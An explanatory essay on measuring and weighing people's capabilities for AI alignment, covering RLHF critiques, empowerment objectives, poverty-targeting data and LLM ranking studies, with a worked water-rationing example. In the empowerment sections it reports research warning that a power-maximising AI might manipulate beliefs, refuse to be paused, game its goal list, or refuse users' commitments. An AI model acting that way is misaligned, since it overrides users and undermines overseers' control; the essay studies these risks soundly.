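In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people pick the better of two answers from a model. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

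To turn choices into scores, researchers usually assume that people pick the better option more often, but not always. If U is an option's score, the chance that someone picks A over B is, in the simplest version,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

If 73 percent of people choose A, its score is about one point higher than B's. If people split evenly, the scores are equal.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approach misses much of what people value. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another but not why, so it is a poor guide to what they would want in a new situation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that preferences record only the conclusion of someone's reasoning, which makes it hard to distinguish a considered change of mind from an arbitrary one.

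Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two options were exactly equal for her, a free plane ticket would be enough to make her move. Many people would still be undecided, and a single score cannot represent this.

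They also cite Sen and Nussbaum on how people adapt their preferences to what is available. More information won't always help such people, since they may already know the facts. When developers pool many people's choices, the result is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for its place in each person's ranking. Someone an outcome would ruin then has no more influence than someone it would mildly annoy.

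Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards for its role, negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A good general-purpose assistant would admit that it is unsure what its user wants, avoid pretending that a hard choice has one right answer, respect her values as they develop, and refuse to help her harm others. They think current training already does some of this, because developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they personally like it.

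*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that the standards for a role can be incommensurable too. That seems right, but it matters more when a decision affects several people and somebody has to make it. When the decision is the user's own, the assistant can explain the options and leave the choice to her.

The proposal is not a capability theory. It contains no list of capabilities and no measure of deprivation, and someone who rejected Sen's approach could accept it. People could negotiate a standard that required an AI system to consider children's capabilities when allocating school places, but they could also leave capabilities out.

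### Who can benefit from an AI tool?

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) propose judging an AI system by its effect on Nussbaum's ten central capabilities. An AI tool expands a capability only for people with the right conversion factors, which are the personal, social and environmental conditions that let someone turn a resource into a capability. Ratti and Graves therefore ask which conversion factors people need to benefit from a tool, and how its developers take those factors into account in its data and design.

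The main real example is a widely used American health-risk algorithm that rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients because it used health care spending as a proxy for need. Suppose two people have equally severe heart disease. One has insurance and a clinic nearby, and runs up $9,000 in bills. The other has neither, and runs up $3,000. An algorithm that goes by spending will favour the first, and checking how accurately it predicts spending will not reveal the problem.

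Ratti and Graves also imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose patients from their medical records. Someone who can't travel to a shop that sells nutritious food is a good candidate, but a homeless patient may have no freezer or microwave. Developers often choose records that are easy to export over scanned documents full of gaps, but the scanned ones may come from underserved areas. A missing test result might mean that a patient had no transport, ignored medical advice or tested herself at home. Developers who treat all missing results as random lose this information.

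Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit to find such problems. Developers document how they built the system, and software searches the document for passages that bear on conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages and then meet the developers to discuss changes. The audit might well catch problems that a comparison of average results by race or sex would miss, but Ratti and Graves don't test how many. It also doesn't rank patients, so if 300 people would benefit and the company can feed only 100, the company still needs a rule for choosing among them.

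Conversion factors also matter for whole countries. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) interprets a 2019 United Nations roadmap on AI in capability terms. The roadmap considers what poorer countries need in order to benefit from AI, including infrastructure, data, human capabilities, and laws based on human rights.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* argues that AI's effect on human development depends on the choices people make about the technology as well as on what it can do. It recommends policies to build economies in which AI complements workers, give people more influence over how companies design and use AI, and modernise education and health care. It doesn't provide a way to decide which of two people a particular AI system affects more.

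### When an AI system wrongs someone

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, had already given a formal account of when an AI system benefits or wrongs a person. They begin with Sen's capability set, Q, and make explicit that it depends on social conditions, such as whether there is a library within reach. They then define two further sets:

- **Q\*** contains the options in Q that keep the person above a minimum level of every basic capability. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's ten as their example.
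- **M** contains the options that are best by the person's own considered values. An option belongs in M if no other option is at least as good for all her goals and better for one of them.

An interaction with an AI system is morally permissible only if it meets two conditions. First, it must not leave Q\* empty, meaning the person must still have some way of living above every minimum. Second, for every option that was in M, she must still have one that is at least as good for all her goals.

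Suppose that an elderly novelist cares about writing and family, and that each of these options would keep her above every minimum:

| Option | Writing (0–10) | Family (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Living alone | 9 | 3 |
| Living with her daughter | 4 | 8 |
| Living in a care home | 4 | 2 |

The first two options are in M, but the care home isn't, because living with her daughter is better for family and no worse for writing. Both conditions allow an AI system to remove the care home option. But if the system's warnings led her family to stop her living alone, it would violate the second condition. It would do so even if life with her daughter improved to 6 for writing and 10 for family, because no remaining option would be as good for her writing as living alone.

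London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only gives someone options that don't matter much to her, such as playing music on a smart speaker without reaching for her phone. A meaningful benefit improves Q\* or M. For example, a meal-planning system might help a person in cognitive decline stay independent.

They describe several wrongs in terms of a person's options. Coercion is threatening to make her options worse, as when a job site demands private data in return for access to vacancies. Deception is hiding or misrepresenting her options. Exploitation is steering her towards an option that is profitable for someone else, and domination is making her choices serve another person's goals, financial or not.

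The two conditions protect each individual, but they are hard to apply when people's interests conflict. Suppose an AI system plans bus routes, and moving a stop would help a disabled woman get to work but prevent a healthy man from spending Sundays in his favourite way. Moving the stop could violate the second condition for him, while leaving it in place takes away nothing she already had. The conditions therefore favour whoever already has the stop. The first condition also gives little protection to someone whose Q\* is already empty, although London and Heidari add that an interaction should not further reduce her basic capabilities. They leave open whose claims should come first.

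Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later cited the model to support the idea that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that an AI system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply the model, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile. London and Heidari wanted to give ethicists and engineers a common vocabulary, and had not intended developers to automate their conditions.

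### Empowerment

Some researchers train an AI assistant to preserve or widen what a person can bring about, whatever her goals are. They try to do this without a list of capabilities or any knowledge of her values.

They call this quantity empowerment and define it using information theory. If A is a person's sequence of actions and S is the state of the world afterwards,

empowerment = max I(A; S)

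Here I(A; S) is the mutual information between A and S, which measures in bits how much we can learn about what happens from her actions. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that the definition concerns potential influence, whether or not she uses it. When each action has only one possible result, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

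Suppose a woman stands in the corner of a large grid. On each turn she can stay where she is or move one square along a row or column, and a box blocks one of the two squares beside her. After two turns she could be on any of four squares, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a robot removes the box, she can reach six squares, and her empowerment rises to log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The robot has helped her without guessing where she wants to go. If the floor were so slippery that her moves didn't affect where she ended up, her empowerment would be zero, even if she could slide to many different squares.

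Exact empowerment is hard to calculate outside small examples. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) therefore uses a substitute that is easier to compute, based on the variety of final states a person can reach. An assistant trained with this substitute helped people with a difficult remote-control task in a simulator. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) presents a method that works in more complex settings. The method outperformed earlier ones on simulated tasks and worked in a cooperative cooking game.

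Myers and colleagues used "effective empowerment", the mutual information between future states and the actions a person actually takes. If the woman in the corner always makes the same two moves, her effective empowerment is zero, even though she could reach six squares. The original definition of empowerment is therefore closer to Sen's idea of a capability, and effective empowerment is closer to a functioning.

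Even the original definition differs from capability in an important way, because it counts reachable states regardless of whether they are worth reaching. Pattanaik and Xu's rule for counting options has much the same problem. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how serious the problem can be. A person has four possible goals and three turns. An AI system can either let her pursue her goals or block all of them and give her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful.

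| What the AI system allows | Possible sequences of events | Empowerment | Goals she can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switchboard | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | 0 |
| Her goals | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.7 bits | 4 |

A person given the switchboard can flip one of seven switches, or none, on each of three turns. If she could pursue her goals instead, she could reach any of the four on any turn, or none at all. An assistant that maximised empowerment would give her the switchboard.

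Heitzig and Potham propose a measure that is closer to Sen's. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability C that she would attain it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and discounting for delay. Her power is then

I = log₂ (sum of C²)

If she is certain to attain either of two goals, her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she has an even chance of attaining each of four goals, her power is log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. A few reliable options can therefore give her more power than many doubtful ones.

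This measure gives the switchboard no value unless someone lists the positions of its switches as possible goals. But every goal on the list counts equally, so being able to choose one's wallpaper adds as much as being able to see a doctor. Heitzig and Potham want the list to cover a wide range of things that people might want, so it will probably include many trivial goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment and power in 50,000 random situations, using C instead of C². Every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. Even then, the two measures put only about 79 percent of pairs of situations in the same order.

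### Paternalism, lists and users' own wishes

An AI system that promotes a person's capabilities might overrule her for her own good. London and Heidari think this can be justified only in narrow circumstances. The system must know what she would choose given her considered values, and she must be unaware of some fact that would change her mind. There must also be no way to tell her in time, and the burden of being overruled must not outweigh what she would otherwise lose. Their example is a friend who pulls you off the wrong train just before it leaves.

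London and Heidari expect AI systems to misjudge people's values often, and think the systems should avoid paternalism wherever possible. Paternalism is easier to defend when the person chose it, as when a sober man installs software to stop himself from sending messages when he is drunk. That defence does not apply to a daughter who monitors her mother's home for safety when her mother cares more about privacy.

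Although empowerment seems less paternalistic, because the assistant doesn't decide what is good for anyone, it could lead the assistant to interfere when people want to give up options, as they often do. An assistant that maximised the number of states a woman could reach might try to stop her from having children, signing a long lease or deleting an account that wastes her time. Refusing to help would reduce her power before she commits, since committing herself is one of the things she can bring about. But she may have fewer options for years afterwards, so an assistant that added up her power over time could still refuse. It would be safer to make the assistant follow her informed instructions about her own life, and to use empowerment only where she has given none.

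Heitzig and Potham expect an AI system that maximised their measure to follow orders and accept correction, because this helps people attain their goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a 2025 paper on a similar objective, warns, however, that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs, or sometimes refuse to let them pause it, if doing so increased total human power.

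Empowerment doesn't avoid the problem of imposed lists either, because somebody has to decide which features of the world count. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the future that an agent seeks to control. If the sensor records where a woman can go but not how much pain she is in, an assistant could raise her empowerment while harming her health. Heitzig and Potham's proposal requires a list of possible goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system could game the choice of that list. People can argue with Nussbaum's list because it is public, but they may never see the list inside an AI system.

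### One person's power and another's

An assistant can also empower its user in ways that disempower someone else, for example by reserving all the best meeting rooms for a manager. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in simulated grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment, then compared its effect on the bystander with the effect of a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

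The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on the conditions. Any reduction counted, so these figures don't show how much empowerment bystanders lost. More capable assistants were not always more harmful, and the objective Yang and colleagues gave the assistant made a large difference.

Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system consider everyone's power. In a simple version of their formula, a person who can attain n goals with certainty adds 1/n to a total that the system tries to keep low. If two people can attain four goals each, the total is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If one of them drops to two goals, the total will be above 1/2 however many goals the other gains, so no gain to the second person can offset the first person's loss.

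The formula can also be used to compare losses. A person who falls from eight goals to four adds 1/8 to the total, and one who falls from two to one adds 1/2. Each has lost half of their goals, or one bit of power, but the second loss counts four times as much. Like the squared deprivation score, the formula accounts for the size of a loss and gives priority to people who are worse off.

None of the other proposals includes a rule for weighing one person's loss against another's. Ratti and Graves compare users to find out who would be unable to benefit from a tool. London and Heidari apply their conditions to each affected person separately, including people who never use the system. Du and Myers and their colleagues designed assistants for a single user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people will ever agree on one scale for ranking all outcomes, but they think some comparisons are easy.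 For example, if one person's refusal to wear a mask would make another severely ill, the illness matters more than the inconvenience. Heitzig and Potham's formula would usually give the same answer, but only because severe illness puts so many goals out of reach.

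## How an AI system could estimate and weigh lost capabilities

An AI system could compare people's losses by combining methods that researchers already use to measure poverty. The procedure below is a proposal whose parts come mostly from Sen and from poverty researchers, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

1. List everyone whom any of the options would affect, as individuals and not as households.
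2. Estimate what each person is able to do and be now, including their conversion factors.
3. Predict what each person would lose under each option, compared with what would happen otherwise, and for how long.
4. Compare the losses, first by dominance and then under every set of weights within a range agreed in advance. Drop any option that does more harm than another under all of them.
5. If more than one option is left, pass the choice to people with the authority to make it, and show them which weights favour which option.

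The first three steps are mostly factual. The fourth depends on value judgments, so someone has to choose the list of capabilities and the range of weights before giving the system any cases.

### Whose water should the city cut?

Suppose that a city is short of water and has asked an AI agent to choose one home to cut off for three months. There are three candidates:

- **Hugo** is rich and lives alone. He rates the loss at 8 out of 10, but he can pay for deliveries.
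- **Amina** is a poor mother who rates the loss at 3. The nearest public tap is a 40-minute round trip away and runs only in the morning, when she is at work. Her daughter Leila would have to leave school to fetch water.
- **Daniel** uses a wheelchair, lives alone and rates the loss at 5. He can't afford deliveries, and there are steps on the way to the tap, so he could not fetch water at all.

An agent that relied on people's own ratings of their loss would cut off Amina's water, because her rating is the lowest. It would not have asked Leila, who has no account with the water company.

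The MPI's water indicator doesn't help much. The public tap is too far to count, because the round trip takes more than 30 minutes. UNDP's list of safe sources includes public taps and protected wells but doesn't mention bottled or delivered water. If deliveries don't count, every home's deprivation score rises by 1/18 and the three are tied. If they do, Hugo loses nothing and the agent would cut him off first, but the agent still couldn't distinguish Amina's loss from Daniel's.

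Using all ten indicators without the poverty cutoff, which distorts losses, would capture Leila's schooling. Her home's score would rise by 4/18, with 1/18 for water and 1/6 for school attendance. But Daniel's score would rise by only 1/18, the same as Hugo's, because no indicator records that Daniel can't get to the tap.

The indicator can also miss a loss altogether. Nivarana's *Not Poor Enough for the Data* describes an Indian village whose water tank satisfied the indicator, even though the pump failed on many days and families walked nearly five kilometres to a lake.

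Suppose an AI system estimates the loss in each person's capability profile on a scale where 100 points is the difference between full capability and none, and a point represents the same amount of loss for everyone.

| Person | Loss of health | Loss of education |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 2 | 0 |
| Amina | 5 | 0 |
| Leila | 5 | 50 |
| Daniel | 100 | 0 |

Hugo loses less health than anyone else and no education, so dominance is enough to choose him. The agent needs no weights.

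Now suppose that the shortage gets worse and the city has to cut off a second home. If health has a weight of *w* and education has the rest, the losses are

Amina's home: 10w + 50(1 − w) = 50 − 40w

Daniel's home: 100w

Neither home dominates, because Daniel loses more health and Leila loses more education. But suppose the city council has agreed that health should get between 40 and 60 percent of the weight. At 40 percent the losses are 34 for Amina's home and 40 for Daniel's, and at 60 percent they are 26 and 60. Amina's home loses less across the whole range, so the agent would cut it off second.

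| Method | First home to lose water | Second home |
|---|---|---|
| Stated loss | Amina's | Daniel's |
| MPI water indicator, if deliveries don't count | Tie | Tie |
| All ten MPI indicators, without the poverty cutoff | Hugo's or Daniel's | The other of these two |
| Individual capability profile | Hugo's | Amina's |

Weights become unavoidable if the city can soften Daniel's loss. Suppose that it has one van, which could bring him enough water to drink and cook with but not to wash, and that this reduces his loss from 100 to 60. At a health weight of 40 percent, his loss is now 24 and that of Amina's home is 34, so the agent should cut him off. At 60 percent, his loss is 36 and theirs is 26, so it should cut them off. The council's range doesn't settle the matter, and the agent should pass it on. (The result hardly depends on adding Amina's loss to Leila's. The two sides are equal at a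 weight of 50 percent if we add them and about 48 percent if we count only Leila.)

Before passing it on, the agent should check for options it has missed. If the van went to Amina, Leila could stay at school, and the two of them would lose only 5 points of health each. Whatever the weights, that is better than cutting off Daniel. Finding a way to avoid the choice, as Kerala did with its school meals, may well be more useful than ranking the people it would hurt.

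These answers are only as good as the numbers in the profile, and an agent would have to get those from somewhere.

### Finding out who is deprived now

Visiting every household is slow and expensive, so researchers have trained computer models to predict poverty from existing data. The best-known case is Novissi, an emergency cash programme that Togo began in April 2020. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped the government, which had no register of people's incomes, extend the programme to the rural poor.

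They first used satellite images to estimate which places were poorest, and the programme concentrated on 100 of Togo's 397 cantons. They then surveyed mobile phone users, trained a model to predict poverty from the way people used their phones, and applied it to everyone else with a phone in those cantons. The programme had enough money for 29 percent of people.

In a test on 8,915 survey respondents, the model missed more than half (53 percent) of those in the poorest 29 percent. It still did better than the other methods available to the government in the emergency, which would have missed between 59 and 78 percent, and better than random selection, which would have missed about 70 percent.

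The model never assessed other people because they had no phone or did not register. In rural areas, 71 percent of men owned a phone but only 33 percent of women did. About 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 percent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. Registering required some reading and a voter's card. A capability measure should count being unable to read and having no phone as deprivations, but these deprivations also keep people out of the data.

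The predictions also go out of date. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14 percent, which nearly canceled the advantage over choosing by place.

In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared phone data with older methods in southern Bangladesh, where a charity was giving cash to the poorest 21 percent of households. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households and checked how well each method identified the poorest.

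| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found | Rank correlation with consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test (a survey of assets and family circumstances) | 52% | 0.65 |
| Phone data | 32% | 0.23 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 30% | 0.40 |
| Meetings of neighbours | 26% | 0.15 |
| Random choice | 21% | 0.00 |

Phone data did slightly better than the neighbours and far worse than the survey. The neighbours may have had a different idea of need, since they were more likely than the phone model to choose widows and widowers, who may lack things that a measure of consumption leaves out. Phone data can still be the best choice when a programme has little money per household screened, because a survey would use up too much of it.

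Accuracy also depends on the outcome being predicted. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, ran the same tests in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predicted and actual multidimensional poverty ranged from 0.29 to 0.57, compared with 0.04 to 0.17 for food security and 0.01 to 0.23 for mental health. Even the best food security predictions explain only about 3 percent of the variation (0.17 squared), so phone records provide very little information about who is going hungry.

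Satellites have a different weakness, in that they observe places rather than people. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) combined satellite and phone data to rank 13,985 small districts in Sri Lanka. Its best model found 83 percent of the poorest quarter, as measured by an asset index. But the index itself identified only 17 of the 25 larger districts with the highest rates of consumption poverty, so even a model that matched the index perfectly would miss some poor places. Errors were also about 11 percent higher in districts unlike their neighbours, which is a problem for poor streets in rich parts of town.

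Even imperfect predictions can save money. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that reducing Togo's national poverty rate to 1 percent would cost 24 percent less with payments based on satellite data alone than with equal payments to everyone. The satellite-based payments would still cost 18 percent more than payments based on survey data, before counting the cost of the survey.

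On this evidence, phone and satellite data can help a government decide where to send help or interviewers first, but they are not good enough for choosing between Amina and Daniel. With only three homes to consider, the city should ask the people involved directly.

Asking people raises a privacy problem, since a full capability profile would include their health, disabilities and family lives. In Bangladesh, the researchers obtained consent and gave the phone companies a program that reduced each person's records to 1,578 statistics, so the researchers never saw the raw records and the companies never saw the unencrypted survey. A city agent could protect people further by asking only questions whose answers might change the decision. Once it knows that Hugo can buy water and the others can't, it doesn't need his medical history or bank balance unless he gives it a reason to look further.

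### Predicting what a decision would take away

The agent can't tell who will lose most just from knowing who is deprived now. The Togo study notes that the people worst hit by a disaster may not be the poorest, and suggests training a model to find those whose consumption has fallen furthest. That would be much closer to measuring affectedness, but the study left it for later work. The four-country study surveyed each country only once, so it couldn't test whether phone data reveal changes either.

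*A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) maps changes in wealth across Africa over decade-long periods. A three-month water cut in one home is far too small and brief to appear on such a map. The map also describes changes that have already happened, whereas the agent has to compare several possible futures.

An AI system could estimate lost capabilities by simulating them. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) describes a simulation of homelessness policy in which each simulated person has resources and conversion factors that determine what they can do, and using one capability can restore another. In principle, a similar model could represent how losing one capability leads to losing others, such as Leila falling behind and not going back to school. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so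 someone would have to find out how often children in Leila's position do go back.

Language models might help here because they contain a great deal of information about how people live. Without being given a rule for it, they could detect that a tap at the top of some steps is no use to Daniel. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) comes closest to testing this ability. Its 400 requests for help, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights groups, come from imaginary people who have rights on paper that they can't use. The requests never state the obstacle outright. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't go to her father's burial because of a travel ban.

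Fifteen models answered the requests, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored all the answers from 1 to 5. All fifteen scored lower on whether the person could act on the advice than on whether the model understood the situation, with an average difference of 24 percent. Some of the advice was very bad. For example, models told a Pakistani child in bonded labour at a brick kiln to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

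The 24 percent is a gap between two scores, not an error rate, and it is shrinking. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for advice that people could use, a gap of 5 percent. It scored lower, at 2.68, for protecting people from punishment by their families, employers or communities. An agent of this quality would probably detect that Daniel couldn't reach the tap, but it might be slower to detect that a neighbour who offers to carry his water could expect something in return.

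HearsayBench tests advice to one person at a time. No published test appears to measure whether language models can rank people by the capabilities they would lose.

### Language models that rank people by need

The closest evidence on ranking comes from services for homeless people. In St. Louis, applicants answer a questionnaire about things like where they sleep and how often they have been in hospital, and the service adds up their answers to get a vulnerability score. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, gave the answers of 1,584 households to two language models. The models compared households two at a time, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking, then repeated the whole process.

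A reliable judge would produce nearly the same ranking twice, with a correlation close to 1. The models' correlations were between 0.03 and 0.48, so a model's two rankings couldn't both be right. The rankings also had almost nothing in common with the official scores, though this alone wouldn't prove the models wrong, since critics have found biases in those scores too.

Missing answers also raised some households' rankings and lowered others'. A person may skip a question about self-harm because it doesn't apply to her, or because it does and she doesn't trust the interviewer. The agent should ask again or give a range of estimates before it makes any decision that depends on a missing answer.

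Both models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because the researchers had promised to keep the data on their own computers. We can therefore learn little from the results about today's strongest models. The results do show that protecting people's privacy can reduce accuracy if it means using a weaker model to judge their answers.

Agreement between reruns is only one kind of consistency. A model might also judge that Amina loses more than Daniel, Daniel more than Hugo, and Hugo more than Amina. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured how often this happens with a coefficient from the 1940s or earlier traditions of testing human judges:

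ζ = 1 − (circular trios found) / (largest possible number of circular trios)

Among 30 people there can be at most 1,120 circular trios, so a model that produced 112 would score 0.9. The researchers tried three small models on the homelessness data and on records from a hospital emergency department. The Llama model was always best at avoiding circular judgments, and the Qwen model at giving the same ranking twice. Someone who ran only one of the tests would have picked a model that did badly on the other.

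A model's rankings can pass both tests and still be unjust. If the model always ranked wheelchair users last, it could produce no circular trios and the same ranking on every run.

Researchers have built tests for bias of this kind, including *AccessEval* (2025) and *DisaBench* (2026). The usual way to look for bias is to change one fact about a person and see whether the answer changes. That would be too crude in the water case, because Daniel's wheelchair ought to change the answer. The agent should predict a bigger loss for him because he can't reach the tap, and it would be biased if it predicted a smaller one on the assumption that a disabled man's life is already so limited that he has little to lose. A better test would move the tap to his door, which should remove most of the difference between his predicted loss and that of a neighbour who can walk.

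### Weights inside the model

If a city asks a language model whose water to shut off, the answer will reflect weights the council did not choose. Pokharel and colleagues found an example of this problem in a 2025 study. They gave eight models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of homeless households and a prediction of how likely each household was to become homeless again. When the models saw only the predictions, seven of the eight mostly gave the better housing to the household with the lower risk, although homelessness services in St. Louis are supposed to put the most vulnerable first.

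*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports another hidden preference. In medical dilemmas where ethical principles conflicted, all eleven models tested chose justice most often, but they usually took it to mean equal shares rather than giving more to those who need more. A model with this leaning might cut off Hugo, Amina and Daniel for a month each because the periods are equal, even though Daniel can't live that long without water.

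The way a case is presented can also affect a model's answer. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) examines how the setup affects a model's medical choices when the facts are the same. The model first gives the probability that each of two patients should have priority, and is then told that one of them is a caregiver. A city should at least present the same case to its agent in several wordings and orders, and treat any change in the answer as a reason to involve a person.

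It would be safer to have the model estimate only the loss in each capability, and to have a few lines of ordinary code apply the council's weights, which anyone could read. This would remove most of the hidden weights. Some would remain in the model's estimates, because scoring the loss of three months of school at 50 points rather than 20 is partly a value judgment. The council could reduce this problem by publishing worked examples for the model to follow.

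People's judgments are inconsistent too. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which people gave diverse and unstable answers about who should get a kidney. Algorithmic predictions can also influence people's choices. In an earlier experiment that Pokharel and colleagues describe, 458 people chose which homeless households to help. Seeing an algorithm's predictions moved some undecided participants towards helping those who were likely to do well, and strengthened others' existing preferences. So when the agent passes the choice between Amina and Daniel to an official, a recommendation at the top of the page could determine her decision. The agent should show her the two losses and the weight at which the answer changes, without a recommendation.

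### Why the agent should still ask people how much they would lose

The ratings in the water case rank the two losses in the wrong order. Amina may give her loss a 3 because she has learned to expect little, and Hugo may give his an 8 because he has guessed what the number is for. The agent still has good reasons to keep ratings as evidence.

In the Bangladesh study, people's ratings of themselves ranked households more accurately than 1,578 statistics about phone use did, but were no better at identifying the poorest fifth. As far as respondents knew, though, no money depended on their answers. Aiken and colleagues doubt that a real programme could rely on self-ratings, because people would exaggerate.

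Ratings can also reveal facts that the agent has missed. Suppose Hugo has a dialysis machine at home, which needs far more clean water than he could get delivered. Nothing about his income or address suggests this, so his 8 would be the only sign that the profile is badly wrong. But he might also have chosen 8 because he wants to fill his swimming pool. The agent can't tell which from the number alone, so it should ask him why he chose it.

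This suggests using high and low ratings differently. A high rating should make the agent look for a loss it hasn't counted. A low one shouldn't reduce its estimate of a loss it has good evidence for, because being content doesn't put Leila back in school. If Hugo exaggerated, the agent would then only question him, and the city could check his answer. Amina might also be tempted to claim falsely that Leila would leave school, but the school's register and the tap's opening hours are fairly easy to check.

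People's own values also matter because the council's weights are meant for everybody and may fit Amina and Daniel badly. The agent could tell them what it expects each of them to lose and ask what would make the cut bearable. Daniel might say he would gladly spend three months at his sister's if the city paid for an accessible taxi to his job. His loss would then be much smaller than 60, and the official might not have to decide how health compares with education.
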